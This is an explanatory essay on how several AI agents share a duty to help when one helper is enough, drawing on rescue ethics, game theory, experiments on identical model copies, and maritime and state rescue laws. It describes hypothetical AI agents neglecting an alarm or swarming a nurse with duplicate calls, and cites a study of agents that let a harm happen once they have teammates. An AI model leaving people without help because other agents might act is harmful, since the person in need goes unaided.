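# How many AI agents can share a duty to help when one is enough

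## What does it mean to share a duty that one agent can discharge?

A shared duty to help falls on several agents at once, but one of them is enough to provide the help. Moral philosophers study such duties through rescue cases, economists through games about volunteering, psychologists through experiments on bystanders, and engineers through groups of robots that could all take the same job. The same situation arises with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their owners with little supervision, because a great many of them can come across the same need at the same moment.

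Suppose a resident's medical alarm in a care home has gone unanswered, and ten AI agents, each with a different owner, notice. Each agent can call the nurse on duty. One call is enough, and each further call takes the nurse away from other patients. Assume the help adds 10 units of value and each call subtracts 1.

An agent discharges the duty by giving the help. If any one of the ten agents gets the message to the nurse, that agent has discharged the duty, and it makes no difference to the resident which one. Neglect is the failure in which no agent helps, as when all ten see the alarm and none calls. Swarming is the failure in which more agents act than are useful, as when all ten call and the nurse spends the next fifteen minutes on the phone.

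Both failures can happen even when no agent is selfish or careless. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "miscoordination" for cases in which agents share a clear objective but cannot fit their actions together to reach it. Ten agents that care only about the residents can fail in this way. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player makes a sacrifice, but each prefers that another player make it, so agents also have a motive to leave the call to someone else.

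Something very like swarming has already happened to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They need only one report of a security flaw to fix it, and duplicates waste their time. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer quoted by Willison (2026), recalled that the project's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, against five to ten a day in early 2026. He said two people using slightly different tools now found the same bug daily, which had never happened before. The list was private, so reporters couldn't see what others had already sent, as Tom's Hardware explained in *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now requires reporters to treat any flaw they found with AI help as public, because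 several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day. The case differs from a rescue by AI agents, because the senders were people using AI tools and they were only reporting bugs. But the reports were well meant and most of the recent ones were correct, and most of the harm came from their number and from the senders not knowing what others had sent.

### One helper, several, or everyone

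What can go wrong with a task depends on how many helpers it needs. The alarm needs only one. Other rescues need several people acting together, as when two hikers may be able to lift a fallen tree off a third but neither could move it alone. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine notes that no one person could have pulled out the boys trapped by rising water in Thailand, and concludes that any duty to rescue them must fall on some organisation or social group. A lone volunteer achieves nothing in such a case, so each potential helper has reason to find out whether the others are coming before setting off.

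Other tasks require everyone to contribute. Suppose the nurse needed the resident's medical history and each of the ten owners held a tenth of it. No agent could then stand in for another. Real cases are seldom so strict. Relieving world poverty is a looser example, and Schwenkenbecher treats the donations of the affluent as contributions to a shared goal of this sort. On this account, donors do not necessarily have to give more when others give too little, or stop giving when others give more than their fair share.

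Both of those answers are wrong for the alarm. If nine agents stay silent, the tenth has to take up all the slack, and once one agent has got through, the other nine should stop. The right action for each agent depends entirely on what the others do, which it may have no way of knowing. From here on, we consider only tasks like this, where one helper is enough.

According to *The nature and limits of the duty of rescue*, virtually everyone believes that we must rescue people from serious danger when doing so takes little sacrifice. We usually picture this duty with a single rescuer. If nine others who could also help are present, the belief is just as plausible, but it no longer settles who should act.

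### AI agents and copies of one model

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, define the kind of AI agent that matters most at present. It consists of a large language model, which is a network trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and software that lets the model run in a loop: it plans a step, acts through the tools it has, observes the result, and repeats. A program without such a loop is not an agent under this definition. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts a definition by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that is based on what an agent can do, which is to take complex, goal-directed actions across several domains with limited outside control. The ten agents in the care home fit both definitions.

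When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that its outputs are of a sort we would associate with planning if a person had produced them, and they imply nothing about a mind. We use "duty" in a similarly limited way, to mean what the agent ought to do, and leave open whether software can owe anything in its own right.

Hammond and colleagues call the person or organisation an agent acts for its principal. The alarm case involves ten principals, which makes the problem harder than it would be inside one company, where a manager could assign the call to one agent. The care home might require every agent that connects to its systems to accept common rules, but agents that learn of the alarm over the open internet may have no rules in common.

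Ten principals may all be using the same model, though. Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying it is easy, and developers can spread the expense over millions of running instances, by Hammond and colleagues' estimate. Each instance, or model copy, has its own instructions, conversation and perhaps memory. For practical purposes it is a separate agent, but it has the same trained network as every other copy. Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw can therefore recur across a whole population of agents, which has no real parallel among employees who think independently.

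Copies of a language model tend to choose alike because, given the same text, they compute the same probabilities for the next word or piece of a word, apart from small technical differences. The software then draws the next word or piece at random according to those probabilities, so copies can still choose differently. They rarely do when the model puts nearly all the probability on one answer.

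In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had models play a two-player game in which each player chooses between two options. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they don't. In one version, the payoffs gave the matching player no reason to prefer either option. The open model Gemma 4, reasoning step by step, picked whichever option the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. The replies split evenly between the two options only because Foster had varied the order in which the prompts listed them.

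In one experiment, rewarding copies of a model for giving different answers made them agree less often, but they still agreed much more often than people did. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, put open questions such as "name a city" to 16 models and to human subjects. When pairs were rewarded for giving the same answer, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time and two humans 31%. When pairs were rewarded for giving different answers, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for humans. These percentages do not carry over to the alarm, where there are only two options and so less room to differ.

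An experiment by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, comes closer to the care home. Four separate calls to one model each had to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity, and the group did worse the further its turnout was from one third. When each agent had its own random identifier, the groups did about as well as if the agents had chosen independently at random. When all four had the same identifier, either all of them or none took part in 91% of the groups running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with about a fifth expected from independent choices. The models behaved as though they read the identifier as a number and took part if it was in the lowest third of its range, so agents with the same identifier made the same choice.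 Average turnout did not change, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

An alarm record also has a number that every agent can see. When Ezaki and colleagues relabelled the shared identifier as belonging to a record instead of the agent, the effect weakened but persisted. 59% of the Sol groups were still unanimous, and the Gemini agents took part only 7% of the time. Nobody in this experiment needed rescuing, and agents might well behave differently if somebody did, but a shared input could still lead them to the same choice.

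Using models from different companies only partly helps. Ballestero and colleagues found a smaller version of the same pattern when they paired different models. In the study by Ezaki and colleagues, Sol and the Gemini models, which come from rival companies, made the same choice in 91% to 95% of cases on one set of identifiers.

Having many watchers is also less reassuring when they are alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten agents running the same small open model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their mistakes coincided so often that the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty were worth hardly more. A mix of two model families did better and was worth a little over two. The models were small by current standards and the task did not involve noticing emergencies, so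 the exact figures matter less than the possibility that ten copies watching one alarm will all misread it in the same way.

### Equilibrium, common knowledge and symmetric agents

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing only its own. In the alarm example, one agent calling while nine hold back is an equilibrium. If the caller held back too, it would lose the help, and any of the nine who also called would take on the burden of calling for no benefit. There are ten such equilibria, one for each agent that could call, and nothing in the example determines which agent does.

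A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else does. Once a student says so aloud, they all know that they all know. This matters in the care home because an agent that believes it alone has seen the alarm has every reason to call, while one that knows nine others have seen it may reasonably wonder whether another agent is already calling.

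Symmetric agents have the same reasoning and the same information, so nothing singles one out to act. Ballestero and colleagues illustrate the problem with two players who win only if they choose different sides of a coin. The players have no dependable way to win unless they can use their names or some other difference between them, or can each choose reliably at random. Ten copies of one model with identical instructions are nearly symmetric. Ten agents with different owners usually differ in something, such as their names, their instructions or when they received the news, but a difference helps only if the agents agree on how to use it.

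### What an allocation rule has to do

An allocation rule determines which of the agents acts, and when. Above all, it must ensure that help is given. It must also avoid useless duplicates. Without that second requirement the problem would be trivial, because every agent could just call. Given the numbers in the example, a missed call is worse than a spare one, which justifies leaning towards calling when in doubt but is nowhere near enough to justify ten calls.

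The rule must also work quickly enough. Hammond and colleagues describe an easy solution for agents that want the same thing and can communicate. One agent announces what it will do and the rest go along with it, since none of them gains by lying or departing from the plan. They also note that communication can use too many resources, or take too long when a decision is needed in a split second. If a resident is lying on the floor, ten programs negotiating over who should call for help would delay that help.

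The agent that announced it would call may crash, lose its connection, or be switched off by its owner before it does. Hammond and colleagues give robustness as one reason for using several agents, since others may succeed where one breaks down. If a rule stops nine agents from calling because the tenth said it would, the group loses that advantage unless the nine can tell that the call never came.

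Finally, the rule must make clear who answers for the result. Reid and colleagues hold that every agent should have an identifiable party answerable for what it does. With ten agents and ten owners, that is necessary but not sufficient. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) shows why with an example in which two factories on a river each decide whether to pollute it, and the fish die only if both do. If both pollute, both are responsible, and the paper describes allowing this as generally a defect in a decision procedure. An unanswered alarm has the same form, with ten parties instead of two, because any one of the agents could have prevented the outcome.

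The paper calls such overlapping blame diffusion of responsibility. More commonly, the phrase means that an agent does less to help because others could help too. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) measures this second effect by testing whether an agent that would step in against a harm when alone lets it happen once it has teammates. Blame can overlap even when no agent does less, since ten agents may all be responsible for making a call and one of them may still make it promptly. A rule that names a single agent in advance formally removes the overlap. But if that agent is down and the other nine can see this, it is hard to believe that they bear no responsibility.

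## Who owes the help when any one of many could give it?

Much of the philosophical work on this question starts from a 1970 paper by Virginia Held, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals be Morally Responsible?* Held imagines seven strangers in a subway car. The second smallest pushes the smallest to the floor, then beats and strangles him to death over about five minutes while the other five watch. None of the five could have stopped the attacker alone, but two or more of them very probably could have, without serious injury. Held thinks the five are responsible as a group, although they have no leader, plan or procedure for making decisions.

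Held also stipulates, in a passage quoted in Lawford-Smith's *What 'We'?* (2015), that the five were few enough to all join in without causing confusion, which rules out swarming. The care-home alarm differs on both counts, since any one of the ten agents can help alone and extra helpers do harm. On the assumed values, one call is worth 9 units (10 for the help, minus 1 for the nurse's time), while ten calls are worth 0, the same as no call.

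*Joint Moral Duties* (Schwenkenbecher 2014) sets out two principles that make the subway car case puzzling: only agents can have duties, and an agent can only have a duty it is able to fulfil. None of the five strangers can stop the attacker alone, so none of them has a duty to stop him. The five together can stop him, but they do not seem to be an agent. It looks as if nobody had a duty to save the victim, which is hard to believe.

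The alarm doesn't raise this puzzle. Each of the ten agents can reach the nurse, so each can have a duty to do so, in the limited sense in which software has duties here. If none of them calls, each has failed to do something it could have done. We still need to know which of them should call. Philosophers have given several answers, but they devised most of them for tasks that need several people, so only some of their arguments carry over to the alarm.

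### Help unless someone else is helping

The simplest answer is that each agent has its own conditional duty. When a task needs several people, the obvious condition is that the others take part too. *Distributing Collective Obligation* (Aas 2015) shows why this fails, using the example of a tow-truck company whose staff don't care about their jobs. If each employee has to do a part only when the others do theirs, nobody has to do anything, or even check whether the others are willing. Aas credits the objection to Robert Goodin, who argued that badly motivated people could release each other from their duties this way.

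For the alarm, the condition is reversed, so each agent must call unless another is calling. Goodin's objection no longer applies, because the others' inaction makes the duty binding. All ten agents comply only if exactly one calls. If none calls, all ten are at fault, and if several call, each caller fails to comply because another is also calling.

A case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows why the duty should depend on what others do. A hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person will step in if you aren't. You could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. The miners will be saved either way, so joining saves nobody and leaves the other ten to die. Joining seems better only if you credit yourself with a quarter of the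 rescue, or 25 lives. In the same way, a second agent that calls the nurse only takes up the nurse's time, and cannot claim half the credit for helping the resident.

Parfit's rescuer knows that the fifth person will step in, but an agent in the care home has to decide before it knows what the others will do. Suppose all ten agents receive the alarm at the same instant. If the condition depends on what the others are doing at that moment, all ten call, because nobody is calling yet. If it depends on what the others will probably do, each agent may conclude that one of the other nine is bound to call, and in that case nobody calls.

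Schwenkenbecher (2019) discusses similar reasoning in *Collective Moral Obligations*, using a real rescue. In 2014, a man became trapped between a train and the platform at a station in Perth, Australia, and dozens of passengers tilted the train to free him. Each passenger could have reasoned that either enough others would push or too few would, so one more push was unlikely to change the outcome. Each could also have said, correctly, that one person's refusal would not by itself ruin the rescue. If everyone had reasoned this way, the man would have stayed trapped. An agent that ignores the alarm has a weaker excuse, because its call alone would be enough if nobody else called. It may still think, with some justification, that its call is unlikely to be needed.

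One repair is to require those who don't act to be ready to act. Aas imagines the bodyguards of the emperor Caligula, who ought to remove him but cannot safely plan it together. A guard who strikes alone will die for nothing, so no single guard has to begin. Some guards would join in if they became confident that the others would, and some would not. None of them acts, and they all have the same evidence, but only the guards who are ready to join are blameless. Aas concludes that each member of an obligated group must either do their part or, while reasonably uncertain about the others, be prepared to act if they become confident that the others will too.

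In the alarm case, each agent must either call or have good reason to think that another agent is calling and be prepared to call if it isn't. An agent that assumes somebody will deal with the alarm and turns to other work has failed in its duty, even if somebody does deal with it. This account is an improvement, but it doesn't settle when an agent that hasn't called is released from the duty, or what counts as good reason at the start, when ten agents have the same information and none has acted.

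### Doing one's best given what the others do

Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) contains the standard example of why it is not enough for each agent to do whatever has the best results given what the others do. Two people, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or not. The numbers give the total value of each outcome.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
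| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. Whiff has done the best thing available given what Poof did, because pushing alone would have reduced the total from 6 to 0, and the same is true of Poof. Both have followed the instruction, but the total is 6, and it would have been 10 if both had pushed.

Blomberg and Petersson discuss a rescue of the same form in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation* (2020). Two neighbours enter a burning building from opposite sides. They save two children if both go to one room, one child if both go to another, and nobody if they separate. It seems obvious that they ought to save the two. But if each asks only "what ought I to do?", each one's answer depends on where the other is going.

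The alarm has a different structure. With two agents instead of ten, the totals are as follows.

| | Second agent calls | Second agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent calls** | 8 | 9 |
| **First agent holds back** | 9 | 0 |

If both agents call, or neither does, either one would have done better to switch. So two agents that each do the best they can given the other's choice always end up with exactly one call, which is the best outcome. They cannot get stuck at something worse, as Whiff and Poof can. But the instruction amounts to "do the opposite of the other agent", which neither can follow without knowing or guessing what the other will do.

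Regan's problem reappears if one agent is better placed than the rest. Suppose one of the ten can text the nurse, which takes half a unit off the benefit instead of a whole one. If it alone acts, the total is 9.5. If another agent phones instead, the total is 9, and adding a text would reduce it to 8.5. Once the wrong agent is calling, no agent can raise the total by changing only its own action. Half a unit is a small loss, but the loss would be serious if the wrong agent were also much slower.

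Regan's solution was for people to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, to produce the best result possible given what everyone else does. If Whiff and Poof are both willing to cooperate, they would both push. If ten agents are willing, the other nine would let the one with the text message act. If nothing distinguished one agent from the rest, they would know only that one of them should call.

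### One duty held by several agents

In *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher argues that the agents hold a single duty jointly. She compares this to playing a duet, which two people can do together but neither can do alone. The duty belongs to all the individuals together, not to a new group agent, and each one's duty to contribute follows from it.

The account relies on we-reasoning. An agent first identifies the best option, including options that only several agents together can carry out, and then works out its own part in it. Whiff sees that the best option is for both agents to push, and so pushes. Without we-reasoning, each of the two hikers who must lift a tree off a third would conclude only "I should help if the other does", which remains true even while both stand and wait. By we-reasoning, each concludes that the two of them should lift the tree,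 and goes over to it or calls to the other.

Schwenkenbecher argues that agents have a joint duty when each has reason, after conscientiously considering the evidence, to think the joint option is morally best and to choose its own part in it on that basis. They must also be able to carry it out together without undue burden, and have no more important duty that conflicts with it. What they owe therefore depends on what they could reasonably know. Since the others rely on evidence too, each agent should provide some, for instance by showing that it is willing to help.

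This theory concerns things that no agent can achieve alone. Schwenkenbecher sets aside tasks that one person could do, noting only that fairness may sometimes make those a shared matter as well. In the alarm case, any agent can make a call, but none can ensure that only one call is made, because any of the other nine could call too. Only the ten together can get help with a single call, so we-reasoning can apply to that goal.

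Schwenkenbecher describes a similar case in which three people are present when a heavy table needs moving, and because of how they have to stand, exactly two can lift it. The three cannot each have a duty to lift, since a three-way attempt would fail. Saying that some pair has the duty leaves open which pair, and naming one would be arbitrary. Schwenkenbecher therefore places the duty on all three, who must make sure that two of them lift and the third keeps out of the way. To do this, they will usually have to communicate, if only by gestures.

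By the same reasoning, each of the ten agents should make sure that exactly one of them calls. If an agent has time, it should look for signs that another is calling, and if it decides to call, it should tell the others. An agent that reaches the nurse without telling the others has helped the resident but done only part of its duty.

We-reasoning is weak here because it needs a single best option. It picks out the option worth 10 over the one worth 6 for Whiff and Poof, and the agent with the text message over the other nine. When ten agents are equally suitable, there are ten equally good options, and an agent that asks "what should we do?" can conclude only that "one of us should call". Schwenkenbecher accepts that agents sometimes cannot work out their parts without communicating, and that a joint duty can lapse if they are unlikely to find the best solution in the time available.

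If the joint duty were the only one, that concession would let the agents' confusion excuse all ten of them in the alarm case. The concession is tolerable because each agent can still call on its own. When there is no time to arrange a single call, each agent still has an individual duty to get help, and fulfilling it is worth the risk of an unnecessary call. Joint duties may explain why the agents should try to coordinate, but they cannot replace the individual duty.

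Blomberg and Petersson raise a different doubt, about whether anyone can have a duty to reason as part of a group. The economist Michael Bacharach held that situations prompt people to identify with a group without their choosing to. There is also no neutral standpoint from which to weigh "what should I do?" against "what should we do?". Blomberg and Petersson reply that people can learn to switch perspectives, as they can learn to see the well-known drawing of a duck as a rabbit. Shouting "You must save the two children!" at the neighbours may also be enough to make them think as a pair. Blomberg and Petersson leave open whether this shows that the neighbours really have a joint duty or only that it is useful to address them as if they did. The practical problem is less troubling for AI agents, because their owners can instruct them to ask "what should we do?".

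### Can an unorganised group have a duty?

Held and, more recently, Bill Wringe go further and attribute the duty to the group itself. Wringe argues that a group need not be an agent to have a duty, as long as it contains agents who can carry the duty out. Schwenkenbecher reports that one attraction of this view is that a single underlying duty explains why each bystander ought to do something. Otherwise there would be several unconnected duties to cooperate. Gunnar Björnsson, who also defends duties in unorganised groups, instead describes individuals as sharing an obligation, and Schwenkenbecher classes his view as a theory of joint duty.

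Only some groups of people can have such a duty. Schmid, in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, requires that the strangers have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should do together. Aas requires that the members have a duty to be ready, and that their readiness make it likely enough that the group will act. Ten agents that are all ready to call will very likely get help to the resident, so on Aas's test they can have a collective duty to get help. It is less clear that they can have a collective duty to get it with only one call, because readiness alone might lead to ten calls.

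Lawford-Smith objects that an unorganised group cannot try to do anything. When philosophers say that a duty requires an ability, they mean roughly that the agent would tend to succeed if it tried, and it is hard to say what trying would be for a group with no way of forming intentions. A group might bring something about by a fluke, but that does not show it had the ability to do so. For example, a cattle farm might close for lack of orders because its customers, who don't know each other, all happened to fall ill, travel or receive food as gifts in the same month.

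Blomberg and Petersson, drawing on Aas, reply that a group tries to do something when each member tries to do its part. A rescue by strangers who respond to each other also does not succeed merely by luck. Lawford-Smith grants that such groups can act reliably, but maintains that the individuals' responsiveness explains this, so a group duty adds nothing. This is persuasive in the alarm case, because the main reason to bring in the group was that it could hold a duty no individual could hold, and here every individual can hold it.

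Deriving one agent's duty from the group's duty is also difficult. Aas quotes Wringe's principle that a member has some obligation, which other considerations can outweigh, to do its part in any set of actions that would together discharge the group's duty. Suppose the ten agents have a duty to get help with exactly one call. Each agent then has an obligation to call, because the group could discharge its duty if that agent called and the rest held back. Each also has an obligation to hold back, because the group could discharge its duty if any one of the other nine called instead.

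In a later version, a member has to do its part in a pattern of action only if the others are doing theirs or are likely to. Stephanie Collins objected that this still gives a member contradictory duties when two patterns are equally likely. Schulz (2023) reports the exchange in *So What's My Part?* and calls this a rather special problem. In the care home, however, the contradiction arises from the start if the ten agents are symmetric, because the ten patterns are then equally good and equally likely.

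### Duties to respond and to organise

Collins and Lawford-Smith hold that only agents can have duties and that an unorganised group is not an agent. Saying of such a group that "they ought to help" can mean at most that its members have certain individual duties. Lawford-Smith allows that it can mean each of them ought to help, but only where success needs everyone or where every further contribution does some good. Neither condition holds in the case of the alarm.

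On this view, the members have duties to respond to one another and to take steps towards forming a group that can act. A responsive person notices what others are doing and fits in with it. Lawford-Smith's example is a student who finds others painting signs for a protest and, without being asked, starts fixing the finished ones to lengths of wood. Members can help form a group by signalling that they are willing if others are, acting on such a signal from someone else, and persuading the reluctant. Once the group exists, it can have a duty of its own and assign tasks to its members.

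Such a group can be easy to form. Lawford-Smith's conditions require somebody to set common goals and a procedure for assigning roles, at least two members to take the procedure's results into account in their own decisions, and somebody to assign the roles. A care home might meet these conditions before any alarm sounds by requiring agents that connect to its systems to accept an order in which they will call.

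During an emergency, a duty to organise is much less useful when the task needs only one helper. In the subway car, somebody has to shout or stand up first so that the others can join in, but in the care home whoever moves first can finish the job by making the call. An agent that could reach the nurse in a second would do better to call and then tell the nine others that it has than to ask them first to form a group.

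Critics object that this view misdescribes what goes wrong. If twenty witnesses watch a person being beaten to death, it seems absurd to say that their only fault was failing to signal to one another. Lawford-Smith accepts this consequence, and even stops calling the suffering avoidable, since no agent had control over it. Neither concession is needed in the alarm case, because each of the ten had control over whether help came. If it didn't come, each failed to get help, not merely to signal.

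Another objection is that signalling seems as pointless as acting when nobody else will join in. Lawford-Smith replies that a person can signal alone and that it usually takes very little effort, perhaps a nod or a name added to an online forum. A harder problem for the alarm case is that everyone may be willing but nobody takes the lead. Lawford-Smith admits that duties to organise do not guarantee success, and that a group of perfectly flexible people would get as little done as a group of perfectly inflexible ones. Ten agents that each wait to fit in with the other nine would be a perfectly flexible group.

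### From "one of us should" to "I should"

All the answers that start from the group face a problem that Schulz describes. If someone asks "what ought I to do about climate change?" and is told "we ought to stop it", the reply may be true, but it doesn't answer the question. A duty is supposed to guide action, and ultimately individuals act, so something has to connect the group's duty with theirs.

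Schulz compares dividing a group's duty to sharing a birthday cake. If ten guests together have a claim to the whole cake, it does not follow that each has a claim to a tenth of it. That requires a further premise, such as that the cake should be divided equally. Schulz calls such a premise a distributive scheme, and argues that group duties need one too, because there are nearly always several ways to divide the work. Some members may get no work at all. In the care home, nine of the ten members get none, and the ten ways of dividing the work differ only in which member does it.

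Collins argues that members of an organised group should use their positions to get the group to distribute roles that would discharge its duty, and then perform the roles they receive. Schulz objects that this endorses whatever distribution the group adopts without saying which it should adopt. Schulz also criticises Schwenkenbecher's *Getting Our Act Together* for treating the fair division of burdens as secondary. In the passage Schulz quotes, Schwenkenbecher argues that an unjust division need not undermine the duty, and that refusing an unfair share is harder to defend when a life is at stake.

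For a single alarm, Schwenkenbecher seems right about fairness. A call is a small burden, and it would be perverse to leave a resident on the floor while deciding whose turn it is. If the same agent had to make every call for a year, its owner might reasonably complain. But even when fairness doesn't matter, the agents need to know which of them should call. The nurse will get one call if all ten know the assignment, even an unfair one, but she may get ten calls or none if they don't.

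Schulz illustrates the value of assigning roles beforehand with a swimmer in trouble 300 metres from the shore and a lifeboat that needs at least three people. If only bystanders are present, they have to work out who will steer and who will pull the swimmer aboard. If the regular crew is there, its members take their usual places, because they solved the same problem when they assigned the roles before the emergency.

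Schwenkenbecher was reluctant to say that two particular people out of three had the duty to lift the table, because the choice would be arbitrary. That is a good reason not to expect moral theory to pick the two, but a rule may still pick them if everyone accepts it in advance. If a lifeboat crew drew lots to decide who steers, the person who drew that job would have just as much of a duty to do it as someone chosen for a non-arbitrary reason.

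## What remains of the duty once someone else has taken it on, or has failed?

Suppose the care home has a rule that picks one of the ten agents, the designated agent, to call the nurse. If the other nine can then forget about the alarm, the rule has released them, meaning that their duty has ended because another agent has taken it on. An agent can also be released because the need has passed, for instance if the nurse is already in the room. If the nine are not released, they have a standby duty to watch whether the help comes and to step in if it doesn't.

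Legislators who give many people the same duty have made different choices about when it ends. A person's release may depend on whether someone else has promised to help, on whether someone else has actually helped, or on the result.

### Ships answering a distress call

The main rule at sea is regulation 33 in chapter V of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, known as SOLAS. The RYA's *SOLAS V regulations for pleasure vessels*, a guide for British boat owners, reproduces the wording. A ship's master who learns that people are in distress and is in a position to help must go to them as fast as possible and, if possible, tell them or the rescue service that the ship is coming. So at first every ship within reach has the duty, and several may set out.

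The master of the ship in distress, or the rescue service, may then requisition whichever of the ships that answered seem best able to help, and those ships must keep going. The other masters' duty ends once they learn that their own ships were not requisitioned and that at least one requisitioned ship is complying. Everyone's duty to go ends if the people in distress, the rescue service or a master who has reached the scene reports that no more help is needed.

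A ship that only promises by radio to come therefore does not release other ships from their duty. They are released when another ship is acting on a requisition, which can be hours before anyone is safe. A report that help is no longer necessary also releases them, and this release depends on the result.

A master may also stay away if the ship is unable to go, or if going seems unreasonable or unnecessary in the special circumstances, but must record the reason in the log. Under Irish law, as set out in the Law Reform Commission's *Merchant Shipping (Safety Convention) Act 1952*, a master who wrongly fails to go faces a fine of up to €5,000, and one who fails to record a reason faces up to €2,000. In the UK, *The Merchant Shipping (Distress Messages) Regulations 1998* also required masters who had said they were coming, but then decided not to, to tell the rescue services as soon as possible,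 since the services might have been counting on them.

The duty to rescue continues after a ship takes survivors aboard. The International Maritime Organization's *Resolution MSC.153(78)* (2004) requires governments to cooperate so that the ship can hand them over with as little further detour as possible, provided that releasing the ship does not put lives in further danger.

### Vermont's bystanders and California's reporters

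Vermont has a general duty to rescue on land. The Vermont General Assembly's *Emergency medical care*, section 519 of title 12 of the state's statutes, requires anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm to give reasonable assistance, if they can do so without danger and without neglecting important duties to others. The duty does not apply if other people are already providing the help. Nobody has to choose the helper or notify the rest, and a promise to help does not release anyone else from the duty. Because the exception is written in the present tense, the duty presumably returns if the helper gives up.

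Vermont's law punishes only wilful violations, with a fine of at most $100. *Duty to Aid the Endangered Act* (1982), an article in the Vermont Law Review, found no record of a prosecution in the law's first fourteen years. The only appeal whose outcome had depended on the statute by then was *State v. Joyce*, in which the state's supreme court held that the statute did not require bystanders to intervene in a fight. So there is little evidence of how Vermont's courts would treat a crowd in which each person thought someone else was helping.

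The statute also protects rescuers from lawsuits for ordinary negligence if they help "in compliance with" the duty. On a narrow reading, someone who joins a rescue already in progress has no duty and therefore no protection. That reading would discourage swarming, but it would also discourage a doctor from taking over from an untrained passer-by. According to the article, courts would be unlikely to adopt it.

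California's law on child abuse covers a task much more like calling a nurse. Teachers, doctors, social workers and many others must telephone the authorities as soon as they can when they reasonably suspect abuse, and send a written report within 36 hours. Santa Cruz County Fire's *Excerpts from the Penal Code* (2021) includes a provision that lets several such people who know of the same case agree on one of them to report for the group. Anyone in the group who knows that the chosen person has failed to report must then make the report.

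Here the others may hold back once someone promises to act, but their duty returns if the result is bad. Telling a supervisor does not count as reporting, and an employer may not instruct staff to leave the report to a supervisor. According to CHILD USA's *California Mandatory Reporting Laws*, failing to report can bring up to six months in jail, a $1,000 fine or both, and the maximum rises to a year and $5,000 if a wilful failure results in death or great bodily injury.

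The provision imposes only part of a standby duty. Members must step in if they know that the report was not made, but they do not have to check whether it was.

### The three rules applied to the alarm

The table shows how many calls the nurse would get if all ten agents followed each rule. With the values assumed earlier, nine calls are worth 1 unit, compared with 9 units for a single call.

| Situation | Sea rule | Vermont | California |
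|---|---|---|---|
| All ten get the alarm at once and cannot communicate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One agent calls, and the others see this before they act | 1, if the others judge further calls unnecessary | 1 | 10, unless they had agreed on a caller |
| One agent takes the job, then crashes without the others knowing | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| The other nine all find out about the crash | 1, if someone requisitions a replacement in time; otherwise 9 | 9 | 9 |

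At sea, it makes sense to send every ship at first because the journey takes long enough for the rescue service to pick one and turn the others back. A phone call takes seconds, so ten agents that all started at once would finish before anyone could choose among them. The sea rule would suit the care home better if the home's own system received the alarm first and requisitioned an agent before any of them called. The system could then also pick the one agent that can send a text message.

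The exception for unnecessary journeys is riskier for the agents than for ships. A master who can see a closer ship on the radar has a good reason to stay away. Each of ten agents might treat the other nine as an equally good reason not to act, in which case all ten would log their reasons and none would make the call.

Vermont's rule works best when an agent breaks a promise to help, because the others were never entitled to rely on that promise. It works less well when help only looks real. If one agent is visibly dialling a number that no longer works, the others may believe that help is under way and hold back. Their violation would not be wilful, so the law gives them little reason to check.

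California's rule produces exactly one call if the agents have time to agree and the chosen agent works. If that agent crashes and the others don't learn of it, the resident gets no help. If they all learn of it at once, all nine must call. Duplicate reports may be acceptable when the alternative is leaving a child in danger, but the care home wants to avoid them. An order of succession would solve that problem, with a second agent stepping in for the first and a third for the second. It would also need a time limit after which the second agent would act.

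### Ships with nobody aboard

Standing by is useless unless the agent can step in, which is now a practical question for ships without crews. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a non-mandatory safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships, as Kei (2026) reports in *MASS Momentum*. A binding framework is planned by 2032, according to The News International's *First global rulebook for autonomous ships to arrive on July 1* (2026).

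An unmanned ship has nobody to pull a swimmer from the water, and normally no food, toilets or beds. Some legal scholars therefore want to hold such ships to a lower standard. They cite the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires a master to go to the rescue only as far as can reasonably be expected. They argue that a rescue can't reasonably be expected from a ship with no means of rescuing anyone.

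Halog, in *(No) Help in Sight?*, replies that a duty to rescue would be pointless if shipowners could escape it by building ships that can't rescue anyone. The duty therefore includes preparing for rescues. An unmanned ship could have devices that let people climb aboard and a shelter stocked with food, water and basic medical supplies. It could then carry the survivors to land, though it could not provide active medical care. Halog thinks the remaining obstacle is mainly cost, which is a poor reason to let people drown.

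A draft of the code likewise called for rescue equipment that works without a crew, safe accommodation for survivors, and a way for them to talk to the people operating the ship from shore. Halog infers that merely passing on a distress signal would not be enough. The adopted version may differ from the draft and does not yet bind anyone.

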